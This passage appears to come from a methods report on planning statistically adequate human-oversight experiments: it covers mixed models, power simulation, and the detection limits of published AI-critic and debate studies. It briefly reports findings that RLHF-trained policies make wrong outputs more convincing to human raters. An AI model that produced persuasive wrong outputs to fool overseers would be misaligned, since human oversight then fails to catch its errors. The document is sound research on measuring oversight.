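A third problem arises when rates are near 0 or 1. If no assisted rater accepts any wrong output from the weakest checkpoint, the best-fitting log-odds for that cell are minus infinity, and the estimates of b₂ and b₃ grow without limit. One level of a predictor then completely determines the answer, which Kimball, Shantz and colleagues (2016) call *quasi-separation* in *Confronting Quasi-Separation in Logistic Mixed Effects for Linguistic Data*. It can occur even in large datasets, and one of their examples has 15,360 trials from 20 people.

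A single rater is much more likely than a whole cell to have no false acceptances. If the false acceptance rate is 0.05, a rater who judges ten wrong outputs has a 60% chance of accepting none of them, compared with 3% if the rate is 0.30. When a rater accepts none, ten verdicts are too few to distinguish true log-odds of −3 from −6. The running example's rates are therefore high enough for a logistic model, but a critic that lowered them close to zero would make its own effect harder to estimate.

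### Simplifying the random effects

When a model fails to converge, analysts most often remove random terms until it does. Kimball and colleagues object that this selects a model because it is easy to fit, rather than because it describes the data better. Trying many models also lets the analyst pick a favorable result and prevents the team from specifying the full analysis in advance.

Deciding before the experiment which random terms to remove first meets most of these objections, but the right order depends on the main question. *ManyBabies 3* (2026), a multi-laboratory study of rule learning in infants, planned to remove the slopes for less central effects first, starting with the slope for an interaction. By the same principle, when the interaction is the main question, its slope should stay, while correlations between random terms can be removed first, followed by slopes that the test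 doesn't need.

There is a serious case for removing even that slope when the data don't support it. Matuschek, Kliegl and colleagues (2015), in *Balancing Type I Error and Power in Linear Mixed Models*, simulated experiments with 50 people and 20 items in which nobody's true response differed from anyone else's. The model with all random slopes had 36% power, and the model with only intercepts had 46%. The larger model's false alarm rate was 3.0%, below the intended 5%. They recommend removing a term if doing so doesn't significantly worsen the fit on a lenient test. When the true slopes were small, this recovered much of the lost power without raising false alarms much above the larger model's maximum. Psycholinguists still disagree about the choice, according to *Apparent Talker Variability and Speaking Style Similarity Can Enhance Comprehension* (2025).

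The model for an oversight experiment should keep the slope, because leaving out a necessary slope can do more harm than keeping an unnecessary one. Keeping an unnecessary slope reduced power by 9 points in the worst case that Matuschek and colleagues simulated, while leaving out a necessary one can raise the false alarm rate from 5% to 40%. The spread in slopes is too uncertain in the programmers' data for a planner to assume that the slope is unnecessary, and a small study may fail to detect that it is needed.

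There is a safer way to simplify if the main question is divergence. For raters who work in both arms, the full model has 16 variances and correlations to estimate: ten for raters, three for outputs and three for checkpoints. But divergence depends only on the assisted slope, so the analyst can fit the assisted arm alone:

log[p/(1 − p)] = a₀ + a₁ × strength + rater intercept + rater slope × strength + output intercept + checkpoint intercept

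This model has five variance and correlation parameters in total. The coefficient a₁ is the slope for the assisted arm. The analyst can fit the same model separately to the unassisted arm, and needs both arms in one model only to test the change in benefit.

### Priors, corrections and two-stage analysis

A Bayesian model adds *priors*, which specify how plausible each value is before seeing the data. *Weakly informative* priors give moderate values more weight but still allow extreme ones if the evidence is strong. In simulations by Eager and Roy, fewer than 1% of the logistic fits failed with such priors. Priors also keep estimates finite when a cell has no acceptances. Hardy and colleagues used priors in their analysis of AI agents because incomplete designs give unstable variance estimates, especially when agents solve almost all tasks or almost none.

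Bates, Kliegl and colleagues (2015) argue instead, in *Parsimonious Mixed Models*, that fits usually fail because the model is too complex for the data, and that Bayesian estimation with weak priors doesn't change this. This is compatible with Eager and Roy's results, because a difference between raters can be real even when the data contain too little information to measure it. In such cases, priors let the software finish by supplying the missing information, so the answer depends partly on the priors.

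The choice of prior matters most for the scatter between checkpoints. Eager and Roy assumed that standard deviations in log-odds were probably below about 2. Around a false acceptance rate of 0.35, a checkpoint scatter of 5 percentage points is only about 0.22 in log-odds, so their prior would allow far more scatter than expected. Data from five checkpoints would do little to narrow the estimate of scatter, so the interval for the slope would be very wide. The scatter between Wang's training runs would justify a tighter prior, but those runs had AI judges and small policies. A team that uses a tighter prior should report how the result changes with a looser one.

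Small-sample corrections address the opposite problem, in which the software understates the uncertainty in its estimates. The best known is the Kenward–Roger correction, which adjusts the standard error and the significance threshold for the uncertainty in the estimated variances. The Change Lab's *A-Priori Power Analysis for Multilevel Models* uses it in a tutorial on testing interactions. The correction is designed for linear models, and the usual R software doesn't offer it for logistic ones. An analyst could instead fit a linear model to the verdicts, coded 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection. The coefficients would then be in percentage points, and the linear approximation would cause little error for rates between 0.30 and 0.60. For rates near 0 or 1, the model could predict probabilities below 0 or above 1.

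A two-stage analysis avoids most of the fitting problems. The analyst first calculates the assisted false acceptance rate at each checkpoint, then fits an ordinary regression line to these rates with a t-test on K − 2 degrees of freedom. This method always converges, works in percentage points, and uses the right threshold for a small number of checkpoints. To test the change in benefit, the analyst regresses each checkpoint's benefit on strength in the same way.

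But a regression on checkpoint averages misses part of the variation between raters. If the raters in a study happen to have steep slopes, they tilt the whole line without moving the checkpoints away from it, so the scatter around the line gives no warning. A t-test on each rater's own slope has the opposite flaw, since it allows for differences between raters but not for unusual checkpoints. The analyst can combine the two:

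variance of the slope = variance from the checkpoint regression + variance from the raters' slopes − variance from judgment noise

The last term is subtracted because the other two both include the noise in individual verdicts. An earlier plan had 20 checkpoints, ten at each end of the scale, and 3,800 judgments by 60 raters. With the scatter and spread assumed in that plan, the formula gives 0.00076 + 0.00064 − 0.00026 = 0.00114, or a standard error of 0.034. The standard error would be 0.028 from the checkpoint regression alone and 0.025 from the raters' slopes alone.

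This two-stage test is probably the best primary analysis for divergence when there are fewer than about 20 checkpoints. The logistic model of the assisted arm is a useful check and becomes more attractive when raters judge unequal numbers of outputs or several raters judge the same ones.

### Estimating power by simulation

No simple formula accounts for three kinds of random variation, a nonlinear scale and a fallback for failed fits, so planners need to estimate power by simulation, as Card and colleagues recommend. The steps below combine their algorithm with advice from the tutorial *Estimating power in (generalized) linear mixed models* (Kumle, Võ and Draschkow, 2021).

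1. Choose the design, the smallest effect that would matter, and the size of every source of variation.
2. Write down the complete analysis, including what happens if the model doesn't converge.
3. Generate one artificial dataset from the assumptions.
4. Run the analysis and record the estimated effect, its P value and any fitting problem.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 at least 1,000 times.
6. Calculate power as the share of datasets with a significant effect in the assumed direction.
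7. Set the true effect to zero and repeat. About 5% of the datasets should now be significant.
8. Vary the assumptions and see how much the power changes.

Power estimates become more precise with more simulated datasets. The Change Lab's tutorial runs only ten simulations to save time and estimates 90% power for its interaction, with a 95% interval from 55.5% to 99.75%. With 1,000 simulations, the margin of error is 2.5 percentage points when the true power is 80%, according to *A power analysis framework*, a paper on planning mosquito control experiments.

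A power simulation should keep failed fits in its count. Barr dropped the roughly 2% of datasets on which the model didn't converge, and Matuschek and colleagues replaced theirs with new ones. That is reasonable for comparing statistical methods, but a team planning an experiment will have to analyze whatever data it gets. The simulation should therefore include step 2. If the team plans to switch to a two-stage test when the logistic model fails, the simulation should switch too.

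Card and colleagues list seven quantities to assume when comparing two systems: the baseline, the effect, how much workers vary in their baselines and in their responses to the system, how much items vary in the same two ways, and the leftover noise. They left out correlations between the random terms, partly because of convergence problems. For yes-or-no verdicts, the leftover noise doesn't have to be assumed separately because the probability determines it. An oversight experiment also has to include checkpoint scatter. The values below are for the running example's assisted arm.

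| Parameter | As a rate | In log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Assisted false acceptance, weakest checkpoint | 0.30 | −0.93 |
| Assisted false acceptance, strongest checkpoint | 0.40 | −0.45 |
| Standard deviation of raters' baselines | 0.15 | 0.66 |
| Standard deviation of raters' slopes | 0.15 | 0.66 |
| Standard deviation of checkpoints around the line | 0.05 | 0.22 |
| Standard deviation between outputs | 0.20 | 0.88 |

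Dividing a standard deviation by p(1 − p), which is about 0.23 for a rate of 0.35, converts it to log-odds. The values in the first two rows are slightly farther from zero than the log-odds of the rates 0.30 and 0.40, because averaging over different raters and checkpoints moves the rates closer to 0.50. The last row matters only when several raters judge the same output. The code omits that row because each output in the plan below gets one verdict.

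The pseudocode simulates the plan with 20 checkpoints and 60 raters. It codes strength as −0.5 and +0.5 so that the variation between raters is the same at both ends of the scale.

```
b0 = -0.69     (log-odds halfway between weakest and strongest)
b1 = 0.49      (change from weakest to strongest)
hits = 0

repeat 1000 times:
    for each of 20 checkpoints:
        strength = -0.5 for ten of them, +0.5 for the other ten
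        scatter  = random normal number with SD 0.22
    for each of 60 raters:
        baseline = random normal number with SD 0.66
        tilt     = random normal number with SD 0.66
    for each of 3,800 wrong outputs (190 per checkpoint):
        give the output to one rater, with equal shares for all
        L = b0 + baseline + scatter + (b1 + tilt) * strength
        accept = 1 with probability 1 / (1 + exp(-L)), otherwise 0
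    run the planned analysis, including its fallback
    if estimated slope > 0 and P <= 0.05:
        hits = hits + 1

power = hits / 1000
```

The earlier formulas give this plan a power of about 80%. A much lower result from the simulation would suggest a mistake in the code or an effect of the logistic scale that the formulas ignore. Running the simulation with b1 set to 0 gives the false alarm rate. To find the power for a change in benefit, the planner adds an unassisted arm with rates of 0.40 and 0.60. The simulation must then also let the response to assistance vary across raters and checkpoints, and let the change in that response with strength vary across raters.

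Computing time may influence the choice of analysis. Eager and Roy report that 2,500 of their simulations took a week on a fast computer. The two-stage test takes a fraction of a second per dataset, so a planner can try dozens of designs with it and save the slower models for the final few.

Kumle and colleagues recommend trying a range of plausible values, because a power estimate is only as accurate as its assumptions. In one of their examples, halving the spread of a predictor changed the power by up to 24 percentage points. For the running example, the most uncertain value is the standard deviation of raters' slopes. A planner could replace 0.15 with 0.10, 0.20 and 0.34 (about 0.44, 0.88 and 1.5 in log-odds), adjusting b0 and b1 each time to keep the average rates at 0.30 and 0.40.

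## Why are published studies too small to show a trend?

A power calculation can also use a finished study's standard errors to estimate how large a trend its design could have detected if the researchers had repeated it at a second policy strength. For most oversight experiments published so far, the benefit of assistance would have had to change by nearly 30 percentage points to be detected, about three times the change in the running example.

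### What the published designs could detect

Saunders and colleagues tested how many planted flaws raters found with and without an AI critic, and the result in each arm had a standard error of 5 points. If the same experiment were run with flawed summaries from a weak policy and a strong one, the change in the critic's benefit between the two policies would combine four such results. Its standard error would be √(4 × 5²) = 10 points, so the minimum change detectable with 80% probability would be 2.8 × 10 = 28 points. The critic's benefit was only 18 points, so it would have to grow to 46 points, or become a harm of 10 points, to change by that much.

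The table repeats this calculation for the other studies, using p = 0.5 where the exact rates aren't known. All figures except the verdicts are in percentage points.

| Study | Verdicts per cell | Effect found at one strength | Minimum detectable change in that effect | Minimum detectable slope in the assisted arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saunders and colleagues, planted flaws | 80 to 100 | 18 | 28 | 20 |
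| Recchia and colleagues, first study | 96 | about 23 | 29 | 20 |
| Recchia and colleagues, second study | 636 | not significant | 11 | 8 |
| Wen and colleagues, with an assisted arm added | about 100 | not measured | 28 | 20 |
| Carro and colleagues, debate against consultancy | 92 and 80 | 9 | 30 | 20 |

These figures are for independent verdicts and two checkpoints that lie exactly on the trend line, so the real minimums are higher. The last row uses accuracy because debate has no false acceptance rate.

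Wen and colleagues compared two policy strengths, but only without assistance. Their design could detect a rise in false acceptance of about 19 points, and they found rises of 18 to 24. Suppose they had added an equally large assisted arm with a critic that stopped the rise completely. A test for a change in the benefit of assistance would still have missed the change about a third of the time on the reading questions and half the time on the programs.

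The second study by Recchia and colleagues, with 636 verdicts on wrong answers in each arm, was almost large enough to detect the running example's 10-point change in benefit. But those verdicts covered only 12 wrong answers. Because both arms judged the same 12, differences in how persuasive the answers were largely cancel out of the benefit, but they don't cancel out of the assisted slope, which determines whether the trends diverge. If the false acceptance rates of individual wrong answers have a standard deviation of 20 points, as assumed earlier, the minimum detectable assisted slope is about 25 points instead of 8.

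When a study is repeated at a second strength, the standard error of the change in its effect is √2 times that of the original effect. The minimum detectable change is therefore 2.8 × √2, or about 4, of the original standard errors. Researchers can reliably detect the complete disappearance of an effect only if it was originally at least 4 standard errors from zero (P < 0.0001). To detect that it has halved, they need an original effect at least 8 standard errors from zero. The benefit in the planted-flaw experiment was 2.5 standard errors from zero.

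Card and colleagues warn against another backward calculation, which is to compute a study's power as if the observed effect were the true one. For the planted flaws, this would give 72%, but if the true benefit was only 10 points, the actual power was 29%. The minimums in the table avoid this problem because they depend on the standard errors and not on the observed effects.

### What significant results look like in a small study

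Suppose the benefit of assistance grows by 10 points and a study measures that growth with a standard error of 10 points. The study has 17% power. An estimate must reach 19.6 points to be significant, so any significant estimate of growth is at least about twice the true value. In 2014, Gelman and the statistician John Carlin named such exaggerations *Type M* errors, for magnitude. A *Type S* error is a significant estimate with the wrong sign, such as a finding that the critic is becoming less helpful when it is improving.

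The next table shows how often both errors occur when the standard error is 10 points. The average estimates ignore the sign.

| True change in benefit | Power | Average significant estimate | Exaggeration | Significant estimates with the wrong sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 5% | 23 points | 12 times | 28% |
| 5 points | 8% | 24 points | 4.8 times | 9% |
| 10 points | 17% | 25 points | 2.5 times | 1% |
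| 20 points | 52% | 28 points | 1.4 times | under 0.1% |
| 28 points | 80% | 32 points | 1.1 times | under 0.1% |

The statistically significant estimates average about 24 points whether the true change is 2 points or 10, so a reader who saw only the significant result would learn almost nothing about the size of the change. Card and colleagues point out that these errors can distort a whole literature if journals and conferences mostly publish significant findings.

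### No significant trend doesn't mean parallel trends

Most studies of this size would find no significant change in the benefit of assistance, but that would not show that the benefit stays the same as policies improve. With a standard error of 10 points, even an estimated change of exactly zero has a 95% confidence interval from about −20 to +20 points. If a critic's benefit started at 18 points, that interval includes both a fall to zero and a doubling.

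Carro and colleagues make this kind of inference about debate. Some of their judges read a debate and then answered the question it was about, while others answered a different question on the same general topic. Final accuracy was 57.6% in the first group and 58.4% in the second, and the researchers took this similarity to suggest that the benefit of debate carries over to related questions. But the interval for the difference runs from −15.0 to +13.3 points, so accuracy on the related question could have been 13 points lower, which would remove most of the 16-point gain that debate produced on the original question.

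Showing that two trends are roughly parallel requires an *equivalence test*. Researchers choose the largest change they would consider unimportant, then check whether the whole confidence interval (usually a 90% one) lies within that limit. If the limit is 10 points and the true change is zero, a study needs about 3,430 judgments of wrong outputs for 80% power. Detecting a 10-point change takes 3,136, so a study too small to detect a change of that size is also too small to rule one out.

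### Small samples outside oversight research

Samples of about 100 items are normal in research on language models. In 2020, Card and colleagues surveyed human evaluations from EMNLP 2019, a major conference on language processing. In 41 papers, they found 117 comparisons that used a rating scale to compare a new system with the best existing one. In 69% of these, people rated 100 items or fewer, and only 18% used more than 200. Three ratings per item was the most common choice (57%).

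They then simulated the typical design, with three raters and 100 items. If raters and items varied as much as in most of the datasets they examined, the design had adequate power only for differences of at least a fifth of the scale. By the √2 rule, a change in that difference between two policy strengths would have to be at least about 28% of the scale to be detected with adequate power, which is similar to the figures for the oversight studies.

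More recent surveys show little sign that researchers now plan their sample sizes more carefully. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) covers 284 papers from 2024 and 2025 in which people judged long texts written by models. Very few used a power analysis to choose the sample size or reported statistical confidence. Only about half included guidelines for the raters or explained why they chose the qualities they measured.

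Human evaluation is also becoming less common. In counts Mei and colleagues made with the help of language models, 61% of 2023 papers on long text generation included human evaluation, compared with 43% of 2025 papers. The use of AI judges appears to be increasing.

Missing details in published studies make it harder to plan the next one. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to extract details of 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 papers published between 2018 and 2025. Reporting improved over that period. Papers frequently state how they recruited annotators and how much was annotated, but they often leave out training and how well annotators agreed, especially when the purpose was to evaluate a model. Without this information, a planner has to guess how much raters vary, and the required number of raters can differ several-fold depending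 on that guess.

### Why the samples stay small

The most obvious cause is cost. *Better than Random* (2024), a survey of 1,404 papers with human evaluation, found 270 that had people judge only part of the test set to save labor and money. In oversight studies, the cost per verdict on a wrong output varies widely. Wen and colleagues paid readers $3 for a right verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one. About half of the outputs were wrong, so each verdict on a wrong output cost about $4.50, including the pay for judging correct outputs. In the first study by Recchia and colleagues, each participant received £18.16 and saw one wrong answer. In the second, each received at least $840 and saw 12, or at least $70 per wrong answer.

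| Pay rates from | Assisted slope of 10 points (784 verdicts) | Change in benefit of 10 points (3,136 verdicts) |
|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues, reading | $3,500 | $14,000 |
| Recchia and colleagues, first study | £14,000 | £57,000 |
| Recchia and colleagues, second study | $55,000 | $220,000 |

These totals leave out recruitment, platform fees and people who drop out. Carro and colleagues recruited about 690 participants to end up with 507, and each judged only one debate or consultancy, to keep one debate from influencing a person's verdict on the next. In the first study by Recchia and colleagues, participants spent a median of 18 minutes on a tutorial, 29 on the questions and 18 on tests afterward, so less than half of the paid time produced verdicts.

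Still, $14,000 is not much for an AI company, so pay can't be the whole explanation. Gold labels are often harder to get than raters. Wen and colleagues say verdicts from experts without time limits are too expensive to collect on a large scale, and they used two existing datasets that had answers. Saunders and colleagues had no gold labels for ordinary summaries. For the planted flaws, the person who wrote each misleading summary also had to describe the flaw and check whether other people's critiques had found it.

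Kunilovskaya and colleagues wanted expert labels for 61 papers to check their language model's work, with at least two people reading each paper and a third settling disagreements where necessary. The labeling cost about €6,300 in staff time and produced usable labels for 41 papers, or about €150 each. The researchers dropped the other 20 because the annotators couldn't agree on how many annotation tasks a paper contained or found it too complex. An oversight study that dropped its hardest cases in this way would lose many of the outputs most likely to fool raters.

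Carro and colleagues avoided some of this expense by writing their own 100 pairs of statements from reliable sources, without having experts verify them. That is reasonable for simple factual claims but wouldn't work for programs or legal arguments that the researchers can't judge themselves.

Comparable checkpoints are also scarce. Saunders and colleagues compared five models with different training data, so they couldn't rank the models by size alone. Recchia and colleagues used commercial OpenAI models, and outside researchers can test only the versions a company makes available. Wen and colleagues trained their own policies and could easily have saved intermediate checkpoints. But having people judge 250 programs from one more checkpoint, at about nine minutes each, would have taken 38 hours, a quarter of the 150 hours their whole human study required.

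### Power for a different question

Some of these teams calculated power, but for effects that were larger or easier to detect than a trend in the benefit. Recchia and colleagues planned their second study to have 90% power if assistance raised accuracy by about 8 points, or 4 more correct answers out of 48. If assistance helped only on the 12 questions that the model got wrong, all 4 extra correct answers would have had to come from those 12 questions, an assistance benefit of 33 points on them.

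Their first study included a test much closer to the one needed to show a trend. Participants who read arguments for both answers moved 0.53 log-odds less toward the model's answer than those who didn't. The team also tested whether this difference depended on the model being right or wrong. The estimated interaction was 0.25 (P = 0.48), which implies a standard error of about 0.35 and a minimum detectable interaction of 1.0. The study had only 32% power to detect an interaction as large as the main effect, so the result is weak evidence about whether an interaction exists.

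Carro and colleagues did plan their sample size to detect an interaction between the type of help and people's prior beliefs. Their power analysis assumed a "medium" effect, conventionally f = 0.25, and gave a minimum sample of 200. The measure f is the standard deviation of the differences that the interaction creates between cells, divided by the standard deviation of individual outcomes. When about half of answers are right, individual outcomes have a standard deviation of about 50 percentage points, so a medium interaction shifts each cell by about 12.5 percentage points.

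In an experiment with two arms and two checkpoints, the four shifts add up to a 50-point change in benefit, which takes only about 126 judgments to detect. The running example's 10-point change corresponds to f = 0.05 and takes 3,136 judgments. Even a "small" effect by the same convention (f = 0.10) is a 20-point change. Someone who enters the standard medium effect into a power calculator will therefore get a sample about 25 times too small for the running example, even though the calculation is correct.

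Other claims about trends come from looking at graphs, which can make weak trends look convincing. Saunders and colleagues relied on graphs for their five-model comparison, and wrote that they had no strong reason to think the improvement in critiques was a fundamental trend. The error bars in their paper show one standard error either side, rather than a 95% confidence interval. If the bars of two independent points are equally long and just touch, the difference between the points is only 1.4 times its standard error, which gives a P value of 0.16.

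Rising points on a graph can also be misleading. With five models, a linear trend is significant only if the correlation between strength and outcome is at least 0.88, so points with a correlation of 0.8 look like a clear trend but aren't significant.

### Large enough to show that an effect exists

None of these studies set out to measure a trend in the benefit. Wen and colleagues wanted to know whether ordinary RLHF makes wrong outputs more convincing to people at all. About 100 verdicts per policy were enough to detect a rise of 20 points, and the team found similar rises with three rewards on two tasks. Saunders and colleagues called their work a proof of concept. When nobody knows whether an effect exists, it makes sense to run a small study first and a larger one only if the result is promising.

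The studies are better evidence that the effects exist than of how large they are. In the planted-flaw experiment, an estimated benefit had to be at least 14 points to be statistically significant. If the true benefit were 12 points, 40% of such experiments would find a significant benefit, and those significant estimates would average 19 points. The published estimate of 18 points is therefore about what we would expect from a significant result if the true benefit were 12 points, but also if it were 18.

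If another team uses an exaggerated published benefit to plan a larger study, their sample will be too small. For example, if they choose a sample that gives 80% power to detect a benefit of 18 points and the true benefit is 12, their power is 46%. For a trend in the benefit, they have no published estimate to plan from.

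## How can a study gain power without more rater hours?

An experimenter who can't collect thousands of extra judgments can often learn more from the ones already planned. Most ways of doing this have drawbacks, such as less realism, a need for extra gold labels or a less direct measure of false acceptance.

### The same outputs in both arms

The easiest method is to show the same outputs in both arms, to different raters, so that differences in how persuasive the outputs are cancel when the benefit is calculated. If these differences have a standard deviation of 0.20, as assumed earlier, and are the same with and without the critic, this removes 0.04 of the 0.25 variance in a verdict. Detecting a change in benefit of 0.10 between two checkpoints then takes 2,634 judgments instead of 3,136. The experimenter also needs gold labels for only 1,317 wrong outputs, because each one is judged in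 both arms. The method doesn't increase the power of the test for divergence, which uses only the assisted arm.

### Screening outputs, and what raters do about it

If the weakest policy is right 50% of the time and the strongest 90%, the smallest test for divergence takes 4,704 judgments when raters see every output. If the experimenter uses the gold labels to show raters equal numbers of wrong and correct outputs from each checkpoint, it takes 1,568. At three minutes per judgment, that is 78 hours instead of 235. But people adjust to how often they see errors, so balancing the outputs may change how often raters accept wrong ones.

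The closest evidence comes from judgments of trivia statements. Schmidt and Heck (2026), in *Multinomial models of the repetition-based truth effect*, told some participants that 30% of the statements were true and others that 70% were. Each figure was accurate for the group that received it. The table shows how often participants accepted false statements that were new to them and on unfamiliar subjects.

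| Experiment | Few statements true | Most statements true | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, no reward for accuracy | 32% | 37% | 5 |
| 2, small reward and regular feedback | 39% | 50% | 11 |
| 3, participants told 25% or 75% | 37% | 52% | 15 |

In the second experiment, acceptance of true statements also rose, from 52% to 63%. Sensitivity (d′) calculated from these averages is about 0.3 in both groups, so participants became more lenient without getting worse at telling true from false.

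People also adapt to the mix of true and false items without being told about it. Orchinik (2024), in *Adaptive Intuitions in Complex Media Environments Shape Belief in Misinformation*, gave people news feeds that were mostly true or mostly false. After seeing many true headlines, they more often mistook a false one for true. The later paper *Adaptive Intuitions Shape Susceptibility to Misinformation* includes a replication with incentives.

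Visual search shows the same pattern on a larger scale. In *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, people found 58% of targets when half of the displays contained one, but 40% when a tenth did. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people demanded more evidence before reporting one. The average shift was 1.8 standard deviations, while sensitivity didn't change significantly. This average is probably too high, since smaller studies found larger shifts.

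These results suggest that if raters judge a mostly wrong policy in one session and a mostly correct one in another, the artificial slope could be 11 points, about as large as the whole assisted slope in the running example. A study can avoid this by mixing the checkpoints in each session, with equal shares of wrong outputs.

Screening still makes raters stricter than they would be in ordinary work, but this reduces the slope only slightly. If it shifted their threshold by as much as in Schmidt and Heck's second experiment, assisted rates of 0.30 and 0.40 would become 0.21 and 0.30, a slope of just under 0.09. Detecting that slope would take about 12% more judgments, a small increase compared with the two-thirds of the work that screening removes.

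The measured benefit is harder to generalize to ordinary work. According to *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, accurate computer prompts reduce the tendency to miss rare targets. If an AI critic does the same, it helps most when errors are rare, and a study in which half the outputs are wrong will underestimate its value.

Feedback can also affect how raters judge outputs. Caruso and colleagues found that the shift was nearly one standard deviation larger when people learned after every trial whether they were right. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) tested feedback on a commercial platform where 290 people looked for cancerous cells in images. A fifth of the unlabeled images showed cancerous cells for everyone, but the share among images with feedback was a fifth for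 one group and half for another. The second group missed fewer cancerous cells in the unlabeled images and raised more false alarms. An oversight study should therefore give no feedback after training, or use the same mix of feedback items in both arms.

Having several raters vote on each output doesn't correct the bias. Epping and colleagues also reanalyzed an experiment in which students missed 51% of cancerous cells when only a tenth of the images showed one. Majority votes of seven students missed even more, because most of the students shared the bias.

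### Confidence instead of yes or no

A rater who is 55% sure that an output is correct and one who is 95% sure both count as accepting it. Signal detection theory gives the cost of discarding this difference. If raters' evidence follows a normal distribution, the share of the information about a small shift that survives in a yes-or-no verdict is

φ(z)² ÷ [p(1 − p)]

where p is the acceptance rate, z is the matching position on the normal curve and φ(z) is the height of the curve there. The result is 64% at an acceptance rate of 0.50 and 34% at 0.10. A scale with five equally used steps keeps about 90%. In the best case, a five-step scale therefore reduces the 784 judgments needed for the assisted slope to about 560.

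Real ratings contain some of this extra information. In the field experiment by Epping and colleagues, individuals missed about 35% to 40% of cancerous cells, whether they gave yes-or-no answers or probabilities. But when a fifth of the feedback images showed cancer, the miss rate was 28% for averages of nine yes-or-no answers and far lower for averages of nine probabilities.

The drawback is that average confidence can change when the false acceptance rate doesn't. If stronger policies made raters less sure of errors they still accepted, average confidence would fall but false acceptance would stay the same. A confidence scale with a cutoff for acceptance, like the one Wen and colleagues used, provides both measures, but the experimenter should choose the primary one before seeing the data.

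### More raters, with fewer judgments each

The earlier plans for detecting the assisted slope needed fewer total judgments with more raters, but every new rater needs training. The table shows those plans with an hour of training added per rater, under the assumptions that half of the outputs are wrong and each judgment takes three minutes.

| Wrong outputs per rater at each of two checkpoints | Raters | Hours of judging | Hours with training |
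|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 412 | 82 | 494 |
| 5 | 98 | 98 | 196 |
| 10 | 59 | 118 | 177 |
| 20 | 40 | 160 | 200 |
| 40 | 30 | 240 | 270 |

The total changes little between 5 and 20 wrong outputs per checkpoint, so a planner doesn't have to find the exact optimum. But short assignments leave too few verdicts to measure any one rater's slope well, which matters if the team wants to know which raters benefit from the critic.

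### Stopping rules

A study can also stop early if the result is already clear, provided the team fixes the stopping rule in advance. Testing at the 5% level halfway through and again at the end gives an 8% chance of a false alarm, and five evenly spaced tests give a 14% chance. The O'Brien–Fleming rule, common in medical trials, keeps the overall chance at 5% with two tests by requiring an estimate at least 2.80 standard errors from zero at the halfway point or 1.98 at the end.

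For the assisted slope, this rule raises the maximum from 784 judgments to 790. If the true slope is 0.10, the study stops halfway about 21% of the time and needs 707 judgments on average. The Pocock rule uses the same threshold of 2.18 at both points. With it, the study stops early 46% of the time and needs about 670 judgments on average, but the maximum rises to 870. Under either rule, studies that stop early tend to overestimate the slope.

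The saving is modest and applies only to judgments, because the team has to train every checkpoint and prepare the questions before the first test. At the halfway point, it may be more useful to estimate how much raters differ, without looking at the average slope, and to hire more raters if they differ more than assumed.

### Pooling raw data

Several laboratories can share the work. The small experiment at the start, with 100 wrong outputs per cell, had 32% power to detect the assisted slope. If four laboratories each ran it and combined their slopes, the power would be 85%. It would be at most 67% if the true slope varied between laboratories with a standard deviation of 0.05.

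Shared data allowed *Beyond AI advice* to combine 10 datasets with over 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people. In five of them, the same people judged the same cases with and without AI advice. Published summaries are often not enough to combine studies. Caruso and colleagues found roughly 140 comparisons that met their criteria but could use fewer than half, because the publications left out necessary data. Pandita and colleagues note that evaluations usually lack identifiers linking each rater's judgments across items, and without them an analyst can't separate differences between raters from chance.

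Each laboratory has to test weak and strong policies in both arms. If one laboratory tests only a weak policy and another only a strong one, a difference between their raters looks like a trend.

### AI judges as a supplement

AI judges are much cheaper than people, but a test on their scores alone can find a difference that human scores don't support. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) gives an example with 860 student essays on four topics. Trained raters had scored the four topics about equally (P = 0.47). Six AI models scored the same essays, and their average agreed well with the human scores (a weighted kappa of 0.66, where 1 is perfect). But a test on the AI scores alone found a highly significant difference between topics (P = 0.0002), because the models overrated essays on one topic and underrated those on another.

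*Prediction-powered inference* corrects such errors with a small random sample of human judgments. For a false acceptance rate, it works as follows.

1. An AI judge predicts, for every wrong output, whether a human rater would accept it.
2. Human raters judge a random sample of these outputs.
3. The analyst compares the AI's acceptance rate on all the outputs with its rate on the sample.
4. The analyst adjusts the human rate by this difference:

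corrected rate = human rate on the sample + λ × (AI rate on all outputs − AI rate on the sample)

Suppose raters accept 35% of 200 sampled outputs. The AI judge accepts 25% of the same 200 but 28% of the full 1,000, which suggests that the sample was slightly less persuasive than the rest. The corrected rate adds this 3-point difference, multiplied by a weight λ, to the raters' 35%, giving 38% when λ = 1. The analyst estimates λ, which lies between 0 and 1, from the data. It is close to 0 when the AI's verdicts don't help predict the human ones, so a poor judge does little harm to the estimate. The confidence interval includes the uncertainty from the human sample.

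The gain depends on ρ², the squared correlation between AI and human verdicts. With n human labels among N outputs, the effective number of labels is

n ÷ [1 − ρ²(1 − n/N)]

The essay example had 30 human labels per topic and a ρ² of 0.42, which gave an effective sample size of about 47 labels per topic. The corrected test found no significant difference (P = 0.31). Across 300 random choices of which essays received human labels, the test gave a false finding 5% of the time, as intended.

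Forty-seven labels are still very few. With that many at each of two checkpoints, the minimum detectable slope is 0.29. An oversight study would probably gain less than the essay example did, because the AI judge has to predict human mistakes. Every output that counts toward false acceptance is wrong, so a perfect fact-checker would reject them all, and its verdicts would not help predict which ones fool people.

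Even a perfect predictor of persuasiveness can't foresee which rater will be careless. If outputs' false acceptance rates have a standard deviation of 0.20, differences between outputs account for only 16% of the variance in single verdicts (0.04 out of 0.25). A judge that sees only the output therefore can't achieve a ρ² above 0.16, and 100 human verdicts can do the work of at most 119. Arawjo considers an AI judge worthwhile from a ρ² of about 0.4 and not worth using below 0.2. Reaching 0.4 would require a standard deviation between outputs of at least 0.32. (The human scores in the essay example averaged two trained raters, which removes some of the noise.)

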